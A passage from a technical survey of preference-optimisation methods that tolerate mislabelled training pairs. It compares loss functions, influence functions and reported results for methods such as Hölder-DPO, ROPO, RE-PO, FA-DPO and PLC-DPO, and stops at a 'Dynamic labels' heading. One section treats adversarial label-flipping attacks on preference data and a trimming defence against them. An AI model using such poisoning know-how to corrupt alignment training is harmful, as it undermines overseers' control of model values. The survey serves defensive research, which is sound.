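Changing β, adding an offset or learning a scale for each prompt keeps the logistic loss, so a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction still gets almost the full gradient weight. Using a different function of the margin can change that weight. Tang and colleagues described a general family in which the loss on a pair is f(z), where z is the margin, and each method corresponds to a choice of f. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO a squared loss and SLiC a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a target. The family also includes the exponential loss, used in older classification methods.

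The table gives the push towards the recorded label, −f′(z), for a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts, a pair at the start of training, and a pair the model already fits.

| Loss | f(z) | Push at z = −5 | Push at z = 0 | Push at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log σ(z) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Squared | (z − 1/2)² | 11 | 1 | −9 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 148 | 1 | 0.01 |

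At z = −5, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.7%. If that label is wrong, its gradient with respect to z is 148 times as large as at the start of training under the exponential loss, 11 times as large under the squared loss and twice as large under the logistic loss. Under the hinge loss, the gradient is unchanged.

No convex loss can improve on the hinge in this respect. A convex loss's push never weakens as the margin z falls, and it must be positive at z = 0 for training to start, so every pair with a negative margin gets at least its starting push. Only a non-convex loss can give strongly contradicted pairs a weaker push than this, but training can then settle on different solutions depending on where it starts.

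### Measuring the effect of one bad pair

Statisticians measure the effect of bad data with an influence function. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the average loss when a share ε of the labels is wrong. The influence function is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0, which measures how quickly the parameters start to change as wrong labels enter the data.

For a smooth loss, this derivative is minus the inverse of the clean loss's curvature times the average gradient on the wrong labels at the clean solution. Because the curvature does not depend on the wrong labels, the influence of one flipped pair depends on its gradient, which is its push times the gradient of the margin.

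An estimator is redescending if this influence falls to zero as the bad data point becomes more extreme. A flipped label is extreme when the clean model strongly favours the rejected response, so that z tends to minus infinity. None of the four losses is redescending, because in this limit DPO's push tends to 1, cDPO's to 0.8 and rDPO's to 1.33 (both with ε = 0.2), and IPO's grows without limit.

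### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, attribute DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels to its use of maximum likelihood. Maximising the likelihood of the labels is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of recorded labels and the model's distribution. That divergence contains log σ(z), where σ(z) is the model's probability for a recorded label. The logarithm falls without limit as this probability approaches zero, so a few labels that the model strongly contradicts can dominate the total loss.

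Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence with a Hölder divergence, which scores a label by a power of its probability, σ(z)^γ, instead of the logarithm. The loss for one pair is

γ · σ(z)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) · σ(z)^γ.

It runs from 0, when the model gives the recorded label no chance, to −1, when the model is certain of it. However wrong a label is, it can add no more than 1 to the loss. Differentiating gives the gradient weight:

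γ(1 + γ) · σ(z)^γ · (1 − σ(z))².

At the default γ = 2, the weight is 0.375 at z = 0, 0.23 at z = −1, 0.012 at z = −3 and 0.0003 at z = −5. A larger γ makes the weight fall faster on contradicted pairs and moves its peak towards pairs that the model already fits. The peak is at σ(z) = γ/(γ + 2), which is 1/3 for γ = 1 and 0.8 for γ = 8.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flipped pair is proportional to σ(z)^γ times its DPO gradient. If the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, this influence vanishes as z tends to minus infinity. Because an influence function describes only small amounts of contamination, for heavier noise they also assume that the average of σ(z)^γ over the flipped labels is close to zero near the clean solution. This assumption is reasonable for obvious pairs but doubtful for close ones. If a pair has a clean preference of 0.6, its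 flipped label has a probability of 0.4, so σ(z)^γ is 0.16 when γ = 2.

#### Fading and correction are different properties

The theorem concerns the exact divergence, which contains a sum over all possible data points. Nobody can compute that sum, so the practical loss averages over the training pairs instead. Fujisawa and colleagues call this approximation coarse and list it as a limitation. A wrong label's influence still fades under the approximation, but the model learns something different.

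Suppose that a share q of the labels on a pair favours A. Balancing the opposing pushes gives, for γ below 2,

z = log[q/(1 − q)] / (2 − γ).

At γ = 1, this is DPO's optimum. The loss then gives little weight to contradicted labels, but with many labels on one pair it still fits the noisy preference q rather than the clean preference p. A redescending loss can therefore fail to reduce the bias from random flips.

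At γ = 2, a different property takes over. The loss on a label and the loss on its reverse add up to −1 at every z. If f(z) is the loss on the clean label, random flips at rate ε turn the average into

(1 − ε)f(z) + ε(−1 − f(z)) = (1 − 2ε)f(z) − ε.

For any ε below one half, this has the same minimum as f(z), so we can minimise it without knowing ε. But the same algebra applies when honest judges disagree, so the loss drives the model towards certainty about the majority preference, as UDPO does with a high assumed flip rate. Fujisawa and colleagues accept this for tasks such as reducing toxicity, where they expect people to share a standard. They advise against it for opinion formation and deliberation, where a minority view is not an error.

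#### Is it the only redescending loss?

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment method is redescending, but they compare only DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. They omit the older noisy likelihood, which also gives a pair less and less weight as the model more strongly contradicts its label.

Their verdict on Dr. DPO is questionable too. They give its influence a nonzero limit, like DPO's. But in a large batch, each pair's push is proportional to

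σ(z)^(1/β′) · (1 − σ(z)).

With γ = 1/β′, this expression matches the one in the Hölder-DPO theorem and tends to zero in the same way. Very small batches are an exception. With a single pair, Dr. DPO reduces to DPO, whereas Hölder-DPO's weight does not depend on the batch.

#### Results with added flips

The first experiment followed the film-review test of Chowdhury and colleagues, with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed. Over ten runs, Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, and its lead held across training steps and sampling temperatures. With 40% of the labels reversed, its average reward was 0.94. Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 for rDPO on a nearly identical task with the same share reversed, so differences in training or tuning may explain part of Hölder-DPO's lead over rDPO.

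A test on larger models used OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, again with 40% of the labels reversed. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO, the two methods whose weights shrink on contradicted pairs, took the top two places with both models. Hölder-DPO led Dr. DPO by just under 3 points.

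### Finding the mislabelled pairs

A model that has not fitted the wrong labels should give them low probabilities, so Fujisawa and colleagues also use Hölder-DPO to clean datasets. They estimate the share of labels that are wrong, then flag that share of the pairs, choosing those with the lowest σ(z). The method needs no clean validation set and no gradients beyond those of ordinary training.

The estimate comes from multiplying the model's distribution by a scale factor ξ. If the loss cancels the effect of the flipped labels, the model has to match only the clean part of the data, which makes up 1 − ε of the total, and the best ξ should be close to that value. (The density power divergence, the Hölder divergence behind the loss above, allows this. Another member of the family is equally robust, but ξ drops out of it.) In practice,

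ξ = mean of σ × (sum of σ^γ) / (sum of σ^(1+γ)),

and the estimated flip rate is 1 − ξ. If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the ratio of sums is 1 and the mean of σ is exactly the clean share. (The paper's formula takes the minimum of 1 − ξ and zero, which would always give zero. It presumably means the maximum.)

On film reviews, the estimate was accurate up to a true flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. The next table gives the results at 40%. Precision is the share of flagged pairs whose labels had been reversed. The last column is a rough calculation from the two columns before it.

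| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Flipped pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At the default γ = 2, almost every flagged pair was mislabelled, but nearly half of the mislabelled pairs went unflagged. Setting γ = 6 would have given nearly the correct flip rate, but choosing it for that reason requires already knowing the correct rate.

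Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which GPT-4's outputs replace low-quality responses. After Hölder-DPO training, Phi-2, a model with under three billion parameters, also won slightly more than half of its comparisons with the GPT-4 responses. The dataset may make detection unusually easy, because GPT-4's style can reveal which response should be preferred.

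#### The estimate for HH-RLHF

On the original HH-RLHF data, with no added flips, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings. But both estimates can include honest disagreement, so their agreement is weak evidence that a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the model becomes certain of every majority preference, as the loss encourages at γ = 2, the formula gives the share of minority votes as the error rate, even if every label was recorded correctly.

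In many of the flagged examples, the model should have refused a harmful request, but both responses provided information. Neither response is good, so swapping the labels would not fix the pair.

Removing the flagged pairs still raised the win rates of all the methods tested, and both DPO and Dr. DPO did better on the cleaned data than Hölder-DPO did on the original data. For HH-RLHF, Hölder-DPO was therefore more useful for filtering the data before training than as the final training objective.

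### ROPO

ROPO, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, filters the data during training. It alternates between training the model on the current pairs and dropping a chosen share ρ with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues derive this rule by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and fixing the sum of the weights. They prove that the weights that minimise the total loss are all 0 or 1. The procedure converges because neither step increases the total loss, but dropping high-loss pairs reduces that total whether or not their labels are wrong.

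The filter therefore needs a loss that separates wrong labels from right ones before training has finished. Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss does this poorly when preferences are close. For example, a dataset with 30% flips might contain two pairs whose correct labels each have a clean probability of 60%, one recorded correctly and one reversed. DPO's optimum gives the correct label a probability of 0.54 and the reversed one 0.46. The reversed label is guaranteed to have the higher loss only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of that optimum, which is hard to achieve partway through training.

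ROPO's own loss has the gradient weight

[4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−z) · [1 + α · σ(z)],

where α is at least 1 and the first factor makes the largest weight equal to 1. Integrating it shows that the loss is a multiple of

−log σ(z) + α · σ(−z),

the DPO loss plus α times the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. The added term has the same symmetry as Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so random flips do not move its minimum. The DPO term keeps its usual sensitivity to flips, and α sets the balance between the two.

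The DPO term keeps ROPO's weight from falling to zero as z tends to minus infinity. The weight instead levels off at 4α/(1 + α)², which is 0.49 for α = 6 and 0.12 for α = 30. At α = 1, the weight never declines.

With 40% of the labels reversed, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4%, while standard DPO's fell by between 4 and almost 22 points on the same datasets. ROPO also discards some prompts and generates new responses to make up for the information in them, so this result doesn't measure the effect of its loss function alone.

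### Bregman preference optimisation

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind DPO-PRO, start from likelihood ratios in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. If a share q of judges prefers A, the odds against A are (1 − q)/q. The model's odds against A are R = e^(−z), so training can aim to make R match the ratio in the data.

A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch. It takes a strictly convex function g, draws the tangent to g at the model's ratio, and measures how far g lies above that tangent at the data's ratio. The data's ratio is unknown for any single pair, but Kim and colleagues show that an equivalent loss needs only the recorded labels:

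g′(R) · R − g(R) − g′(1/R).

Every choice of g leads to the same optimal policy as DPO if the model is flexible enough. One choice gives DPO itself. Their preferred choice, the scaled Basu power divergence, has two settings, λ and s, and gives the loss

e^(−(λ+1)z) / [s(λ + 1)] − e^(λz) / (sλ).

The resulting weight on a pair is [e^(−(λ+1)z) + e^(λz)]/s. Robust statistics also uses Basu's divergence to limit the effect of outliers, and the Hölder-DPO loss comes from it. But applying the divergence to ratios instead of probabilities increases the effect of outliers. The table shows each loss's push relative to its own push at z = 0, calculated from the formulas.

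| Loss | z = −5 | z = −3 | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| ROPO, α = 6 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Scaled Basu power, λ = 0.5 | 904 | 45 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 2.2 |

At λ = 0.5, a wrong label at z = −5 would have about 900 times its starting weight. The scale s can't prevent this, because it multiplies the weights of all pairs equally. The optimum doesn't protect against wrong labels either, because it matches the recorded preferences, including the flipped ones.

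The main results of Kim and colleagues concern general quality, not resistance to flipped labels. Their loss improved the win rate and diversity of responses over DPO in dialogues with Pythia-2.8B, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2.

The framework allows robust losses. For example, the function g(R) = 1/(2(1 + R)) is strictly convex for positive ratios, and substituting it into the general formula gives σ(z)² − 2σ(z) plus a constant. This is the practical Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 1. The choice of g therefore determines whether a contradicted label gains or loses weight.

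### When an attacker chooses the flips

Redescending losses give little weight to labels that strongly disagree with the current model. An attacker who reverses many similar labels could make the model learn the reversed preference, and the correct labels would then lose their weight. In their October 2026 defence, Yang and colleagues avoid this dependence on the current model by deciding before training which pairs to drop.

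Reversing a label changes a pair's push by exactly 1 at every z, and the defence relies on this. In the log-linear policies analysed, the reversal therefore shifts the gradient by βv whatever the current parameters are, where v is the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. The length of βv, which is the pair's impact score, doesn't depend on which response is labelled "chosen", so the attacker can't hide a pair by reversing its label.

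Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs standard DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but reduces their weights, most of all for the highest scores. Both also discard or weaken correct labels.

#### What the bounds guarantee

Suppose the attacker reverses at most K of N labels. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ be the next highest score. After trimming, the flipped labels that remain can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Trimming also shifts the gradient away from that of the full clean dataset, by at most (Kδ + S)/N.

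If training also stays within a bounded region around the reference model, the learned parameters differ from those of clean DPO by at most the total gradient shift divided by the curvature of the loss, however long training lasts. The curvature can be very small, which makes this bound loose. A quadratic penalty on distance from the reference model raises the curvature but adds its own bias. The guarantee also requires K to be at least the true number of flips.

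The bounds do not show that trimming is better than standard DPO. By the same reasoning, K flips can shift standard DPO's average gradient by at most S/N, which is one of the terms in Trim-K's bound. If every pair had a score of 1 and K were 30% of the data, the bound would be 0.30 for DPO and 1.03 for Trim-K. The actual shift from trimming can be much smaller than its bound if the remaining pairs resemble the full dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank methods.

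#### The trimming experiments

The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, with 48,000 labels reversed. The policies were log-linear models on fixed text embeddings, not fine-tuned language models. Yang and colleagues measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, so lower is better.

When the attacker reversed the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best possible case for Trim-K, because it was given the number of flips and removed exactly the reversed pairs. The gain was smaller against an attack that steered the policy towards a chosen target. With the quadratic penalty applied to all methods, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 for Trim-K.

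In further tests that included HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, both penalised versions beat DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the harm from losing good data and from the penalty could outweigh the benefit.

### Correct labels on pairs the model gets wrong

A redescending loss reduces the weight of every strongly contradicted label, including correct ones. One might expect this to do the most damage early in training, when the model knows least. But every pair starts at z = 0, where Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 gives its maximum weight. (Large values of γ do slow the start: at γ = 8, the initial weight is only 0.07.)

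The danger comes later, when training on other pairs has pushed a correctly labelled pair to a negative margin. Suppose the pair's margin z can move freely, and measure training as the learning rate times the number of steps. A correct label raises z from −3 to 0 in about 4 units under DPO, but needs about 50 under Hölder-DPO at γ = 2. From z = −5, the figures are about 6 and 1,900. Hölder-DPO protects against wrong labels to the same degree because its weight is symmetric, so a wrong label also needs about 50 units to lower a correct margin from 3 to 0.

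Similar pairs with correct labels can help the model learn a hard example, since their updates change the same parameters, but not if the model is wrong about the whole group. If longer answers are better in most of the data, a model may learn to prefer length everywhere. Pairs in which the shorter answer is better then get negative margins, so the loss gives less weight to the examples that could have corrected the mistake. Average rewards and win rates can hide this failure, especially if such pairs are rare.

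Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the flip rate. If a model's probabilities are accurate and 20% of labels are flipped at random, only 17% of the labels it contradicts at z = −3 match what the judge chose. With 2% flips, 71% do, and DPO's heavy weight on them is justified. This fits the HH-RLHF result, where DPO overtook Hölder-DPO once the suspect pairs were removed. The noisy likelihood adjusts to the flip rate through ε, while Hölder-DPO at a fixed γ applies the same discount to clean and noisy data. ROPO's weight floor is a compromise. At α = 6, a label that the model strongly contradicts keeps about half of the maximum weight, whether it is correct or wrong.

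## Can the noise be estimated from the data itself?

rDPO and the noisy likelihood both need a flip rate, and the labels alone do not supply one. Suppose that 74% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour response A. The clean probability p could be 0.74 with no flips, 0.9 with 20% flips, or 1 with 26% flips, because ε + (1 − 2ε)p equals 0.74 in all three cases. Statisticians call ε unidentifiable here, since different values predict exactly the same data. More labels of the same kind would measure the 74% more precisely and still fit all three explanations.

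The labels set an upper limit on the flip rate, assuming it is below one half. If 74% of the labels on a group of pairs agree, the flip rate can be at most 26%. A group with stronger agreement lowers the limit. If 95% of the labels agree on another group, a flip rate common to all pairs can be at most 5%.

Narrowing the noise estimate further requires extra information: repeated labels from identified annotators, an assumption about which pairs get flipped, a set of clean validation labels, or trust in the model's own predictions. Most of the methods below are described as using one of the first three, but all of them also rely on the model's predictions.

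### What repeated labels can settle

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that three annotators label the same pairs and err independently at rates ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. Let C₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of the first two annotators, minus one. A little algebra gives C₁₂ = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), and therefore

(1 − 2ε₁)² = C₁₂ · C₁₃ / C₂₃.

If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, we can calculate that their respective error rates are 10%, 20% and 30% without knowing the correct answer for any pair.

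This result changes if the pairs are close calls. If honest judges would prefer the better response only 90% of the time, every C is multiplied by (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The same three agreement rates then imply error rates of 0%, 12.5% and 25%. Repeated labels can therefore show which annotators are less reliable, but they can't separate carelessness from honest disagreement without an assumption about how close the pairs are.

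### RE-PO: a reliability for each annotator

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates true labels and annotators' error rates together. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to preference optimisation. The name stands for robust enhanced policy optimisation, though an earlier version was called Robust Preference Optimization. Each annotator k has a reliability ηₖ = 1 − εₖ, the probability that a label from that annotator matches the clean one. Training alternates between the two steps of expectation–maximisation.

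The first step calculates w, the posterior probability that a recorded label is correct, as in the noisy likelihood but with 1 − ε replaced by ηₖ, the estimated probability that annotator k labels a pair correctly. The second step trains the model with w as a soft label and sets ηₖ to the average w of annotator k's labels. Averaging over the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so in practice each batch moves ηₖ a tenth of the way towards the average for that annotator's labels in the batch.

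Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.2 and the annotator's reliability is 0.8. The probability that the recorded response is better and the annotator chose correctly is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that the other response is better and the annotator chose wrongly is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These are equal, so the probability that the label is correct is w = 0.5. The push towards the recorded label is w − σ(z) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with 0.8 under DPO.

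With DPO as the base loss and reliability above one half, a suspicious pair still pushes the model weakly towards its recorded label, because w is always larger than σ(z). Cao and colleagues write that a low posterior reverses the direction of training, towards the opposite label, but this cannot happen under these conditions. The gradient is the same as that of the noisy likelihood, and RE-PO adds a way to learn ε.

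Cao and colleagues prove that the learned reliability converges to the true one from any starting value between 0 and 1, provided that the model's probabilities equal the clean preference probabilities and are not all one half. That condition assumes away the identification problem, because the estimate depends on the model's predictions. In the opening example, a model that predicts 0.9 leads to a reliability of 0.8, which may be correct. A model that has fitted the recorded labels predicts 0.74 and leads to a reliability of 1, which implies that the labels contain no errors. An overconfident model that predicts 1 leads to a reliability of 0.74, which implies that every minority vote is a mistake.

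#### Gains across four objectives

RE-PO can wrap other losses too. It converts any preference loss into a probability by comparing the loss on the recorded label with the loss on its reverse:

probability of the recorded preference = σ(loss on the reverse − loss on the recorded label).

For DPO this returns σ(z). Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, which drops the reference model and adds a term to raise the chosen response's probability. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the standard loss, the same loss with label smoothing, and the RE-PO version.

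| Base loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Smoothed | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO scored higher than the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7 points, and higher than label smoothing in six of them. In the same test, rDPO scored 28.1% and 37.3%, and Hölder-DPO scored 30.1% and 39.3%. (The figure of 48.6% for IPO's Llama baseline in the paper's text is a misprint.)

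The gains are weaker evidence about noise than they appear. The researchers did not reverse any labels, so nobody knows how many were wrong, and the data did not identify annotators, so RE-PO learned a single reliability for the whole dataset. In the IPO experiment, RE-PO also changed the loss. IPO's squared losses on the recorded label and its reverse differ by 2h/β, so the RE-PO version is a logistic loss in h and no longer has IPO's target margin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can change in this way.

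The largest gain, 7 points for DPO on Mistral-7B, depended on the starting value for reliability, which makes no difference in the theorem. The model scored 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, but about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

A test on MultiPref estimated a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but a tail of annotators fell well below. Raising the starting value moved the main group closer to 1, but the tail remained. One would expect this if the data can be used to rank annotators but not to determine their overall level of reliability. An annotator in the tail may be careless or have tastes that few others share.

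Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as probably incorrect do look wrong. In one UltraFeedback example, the response must give the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response marked as better gives the right number but then adds a long series of made-up questions and answers, and some of the answers are wrong. The other response gives the same number with one line of explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037.

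### FA-DPO: predicting which pairs get flipped

Without annotator identities, a method can look for patterns in the pairs themselves. *When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, assumes that some pairs are harder to label than others and that measurable features reveal which. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression:

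ε(x, A, B) = σ(weighted sum of features + constant).

The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO-implied rewards. Swapping the two responses therefore doesn't change the features. The regression can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, but it can't learn a length bias, in which mistakes favour the longer response.

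FA-DPO uses the predicted flip rate in the noisy likelihood. Because this rate may exceed one half for a pair, FA-DPO can reverse a label, which RE-PO does not do when the annotator is fairly reliable. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.2, a flip rate of 0.2 produces a push of 0.3 towards the recorded winner, a rate of 0.5 produces no push, and a rate of 0.8 produces a push of 0.14 towards the other response.

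Training starts with a warm-up that uses the partly trained language model to help fit the regression. It then alternates between batches that update the regression and batches that update the language model.

Two theorems support the method. The first is that minimising the FA-DPO loss on flipped data gives the same solution as minimising the DPO loss on clean data, if the flip rates are exactly right. The second is that the regression converges quickly to the right flip rates if the language model's preference probabilities are exactly right and the features vary enough. Each theorem assumes the other's result, and neither covers the actual procedure, which starts without the right flip rates or the right preference probabilities.

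#### Tests on predictable flips

To create noise, the researchers drew a random regression on the same kinds of features, adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a flip probability above 0.8, and reversed the labels of all those pairs. The table shows results with 40% of labels reversed. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

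| Model and dataset | Accuracy: DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

FA-DPO was the most accurate method in every row, beating ROPO, which came second, by 12 to 37 points. On Golden HH, FA-DPO's accuracy was less than one point lower with 40% of the labels flipped than with clean data.

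These flips suited FA-DPO about as well as random flips suit rDPO, because a pair's features determined whether its label was wrong. A method that learned the rule could therefore correct the wrong labels. The researchers tried to make the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. The other methods assume that similar pairs have a mix of correct and wrong labels, but here entire regions of the data had only wrong labels.

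FA-DPO could recover only because the language model generalised from correctly labelled regions. A policy that preferred good answers among short pairs and bad answers among long ones would have fitted the recorded labels just as well. The experiment therefore shows how much one can gain when the noise has a simple form and the model generalises correctly. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, where any errors came from the original labelling, Pythia-1B's win rate was 67% with both FA-DPO and DPO.

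### Learning weights from a clean validation set

A small set of trusted labels provides evidence from outside the noisy data. Meta-reweighting uses a small network to weight each training pair, and trains that network so that the language model does well on the trusted labels. At each step, the procedure tries an update, measures the loss on the trusted labels, and raises the weights of the pairs whose gradients reduced that loss.

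Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what the ideal weights would be. If labels for A have weight g_A and labels for B have weight g_B, the optimum for a pair moves from log[q/(1 − q)] to

z = log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g_A/g_B).

To recover p = 0.9 from q = 0.74, each label for A must have 3.2 times the weight of a label for B. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal meta-reweighting finds the correct ratio of weights for every pair. The proof assumes that the validation data represents the clean preference on every kind of pair and that the weights can take any value.

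Clean labels are expensive, so the practical method uses the language model's consistency with itself instead. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and rewards weights that lead the model to the same preference for the original and back-translated prompts. It includes only pairs on which the model's confidence is at least 60%.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B with random label flips at three rates. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of standard DPO, and ties did not count as wins.

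| Method | Reddit summaries: 20% flips | 30% | 40% | HH dialogues: 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Weights from clean labels | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |
| Weights from consistency | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

Consistency did better than clean labels in four of the six settings. Qu and colleagues suggest that their clean set may not have represented the full range of preferences, and they don't conclude that clean labels are useless. Random flips also help consistency, because they leave most labels correct on every kind of pair, so a model's confident predictions are usually right.

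The learned weights show where the method had too little evidence to distinguish correctly labelled pairs from reversed ones. On the summaries, with 20% of labels flipped, correctly labelled pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On the dialogues with 40% flipped, they were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

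Cho and colleagues use no outside evidence at all in PLC-DPO, which dates from August 2026. The initials stand for posterior label correction. RE-PO allows a label to be right or wrong, and PLC-DPO adds the possibility that the two responses are about equally good. Each state has its own loss:

- clean: −log σ(z), the usual DPO loss;
- flipped: −log σ(−z), the DPO loss for the opposite label;
- tied: log(1 + e^|z|), which has its minimum at z = 0.

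The margin determines how much weight each state gets. PLC-DPO standardises the scaled margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. If s is the result, the scores for clean, flipped and tied are s/0.55, −s/0.55 and −|s|/1.15, each plus a constant, and a softmax turns them into three weights that sum to one. With equal constants, a pair one standard deviation below average (s = −1) gets weights of 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for tied.

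For the first 7% of training, the method uses plain DPO. The corrected loss then gradually replaces it, but only for pairs on which one state clearly dominates. The method needs no extra passes through the model and ran no slower than DPO.

Because the margin is standardised, a pair counts as flipped when its margin is well below average, even if the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average scaled margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair at z = 1 has s = −1 and a flipped weight of 0.91, although the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.73. Clean data always contains pairs with below-average margins, so some of its correct labels will look flipped. Cho and colleagues therefore warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

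#### Results over 57 combinations

The main comparison covers 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged each method against DPO trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no improvement over DPO.

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | ROPO, 59.6% |
| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3% | rDPO, 78.9% |
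| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | RE-PO, 49.9% |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | Dr. DPO, 49.2% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | rDPO, 55.5% |

PLC-DPO has the best overall average because it did well on both of the datasets where any method could gain much over DPO. ROPO nearly matches it on UltraFeedback, but averaged only 39% on Golden HH and 35% on Nectar. The rDPO figure may not refer to the loss that corrects for flips, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on controlling response length for this baseline. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, which is no better than DPO and well below the result in its own paper, though that paper used different starting models and settings.

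PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew with the share of reversed labels. On Nectar, it won 50% of comparisons with DPO on the original labels, 56.5% with 20% of labels reversed and 72.3% with 30% reversed. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 58.3% to 68.5%.

The tied state contributed less than this last result suggests. Removing it lowered the average win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, whereas removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. On MultiPref, the average weight for a tie rose only slightly, from 0.08 when the annotators were unanimous to 0.10 when most of them had called a tie. With equal constants, the tied state can never have the largest weight. At s = 0, all three weights are one third, and the pair falls back to plain DPO.

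### Dynamic labels

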